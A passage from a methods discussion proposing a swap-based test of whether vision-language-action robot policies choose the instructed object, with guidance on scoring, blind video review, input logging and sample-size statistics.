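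The test protocol can reverse the ranking of two policies. For example, one policy might ignore its instruction but complete 95% of the tasks it attempts, while another always chooses the right object but completes only 60%. In scenes with one plausible task, the first would score 95% and the second 60%. In scenes with two objects, each requested equally often, the first would fall to 47.5% and the second would stay at 60%. If the test scored only the choice of object in these scenes, the first would get 50% and the second 100%.

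### A minimal test of target choice

This example suggests a small test that could distinguish a grounded policy from both kinds of lookup. The tester places two objects that the robot can grasp equally well in one scene, requests each from the same start state, then swaps the objects and requests each again. The policy passes this block of four rollouts only if it chooses the correct object every time.

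A policy that looks up its action from the scene alone or the instruction alone gets at most two of the four combinations right, because it ignores either the instruction or the swap. A policy that chooses at random passes one block in 16 on average. At least one of the four combinations must also be missing from the training data, because otherwise a policy could pass by looking up the scene and instruction together.

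Measuring how much a new word changes the predicted motion does not show whether the policy uses the instruction appropriately. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own experiments, which show only that language influences the action, and recommends tests with counterfactual targets or complete rollouts.

Before running the policy, the tester should confirm that all four requests are possible. In simulation, a simple program like the one Chen and colleagues used for LIBERO-PRO can check this. On a real robot, a person can attempt the requests by operating the arm with the same camera views and time limit as the policy. Discarding impossible scenes then prevents the tester from dropping inconvenient ones later.

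The main score is the first object the gripper closes on, and task completion is a separate score. Rollouts in which the gripper closes on nothing should be counted separately, since they may be control failures. For real robots, a scorer can watch the video without seeing the instruction or the policy's name and write down which object the robot chose. This extends Toyota's blind procedure by also hiding the instruction. The time limit should allow a second attempt, and the record should include what the robot does after a slip.

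The test software should save the exact text and images that enter the network, after all preprocessing. In systems with several parts, it should also save what passes between them. For example, the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* has a planner that converts reworded instructions before they reach the arm controller. The arm controller never receives the new wording, so the model's score on reworded instructions measures how well the planner interprets them.

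Fifty scenes, with a block of four rollouts each, would need 200 rollouts per policy, with the checkpoint fixed beforehand. The statistics should treat each scene as one unit because the four rollouts in a block are related. If a policy passed none of the 50 blocks, its true pass rate would be below about 7%, by the Wilson interval. A policy that chose correctly 90% of the time, independently in each rollout, would pass about 66% of blocks.

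RoboArena's evaluators could run the same test while still choosing the kitchen and its contents. They would need to request each of two objects instead of only one, then swap the objects and repeat both requests.
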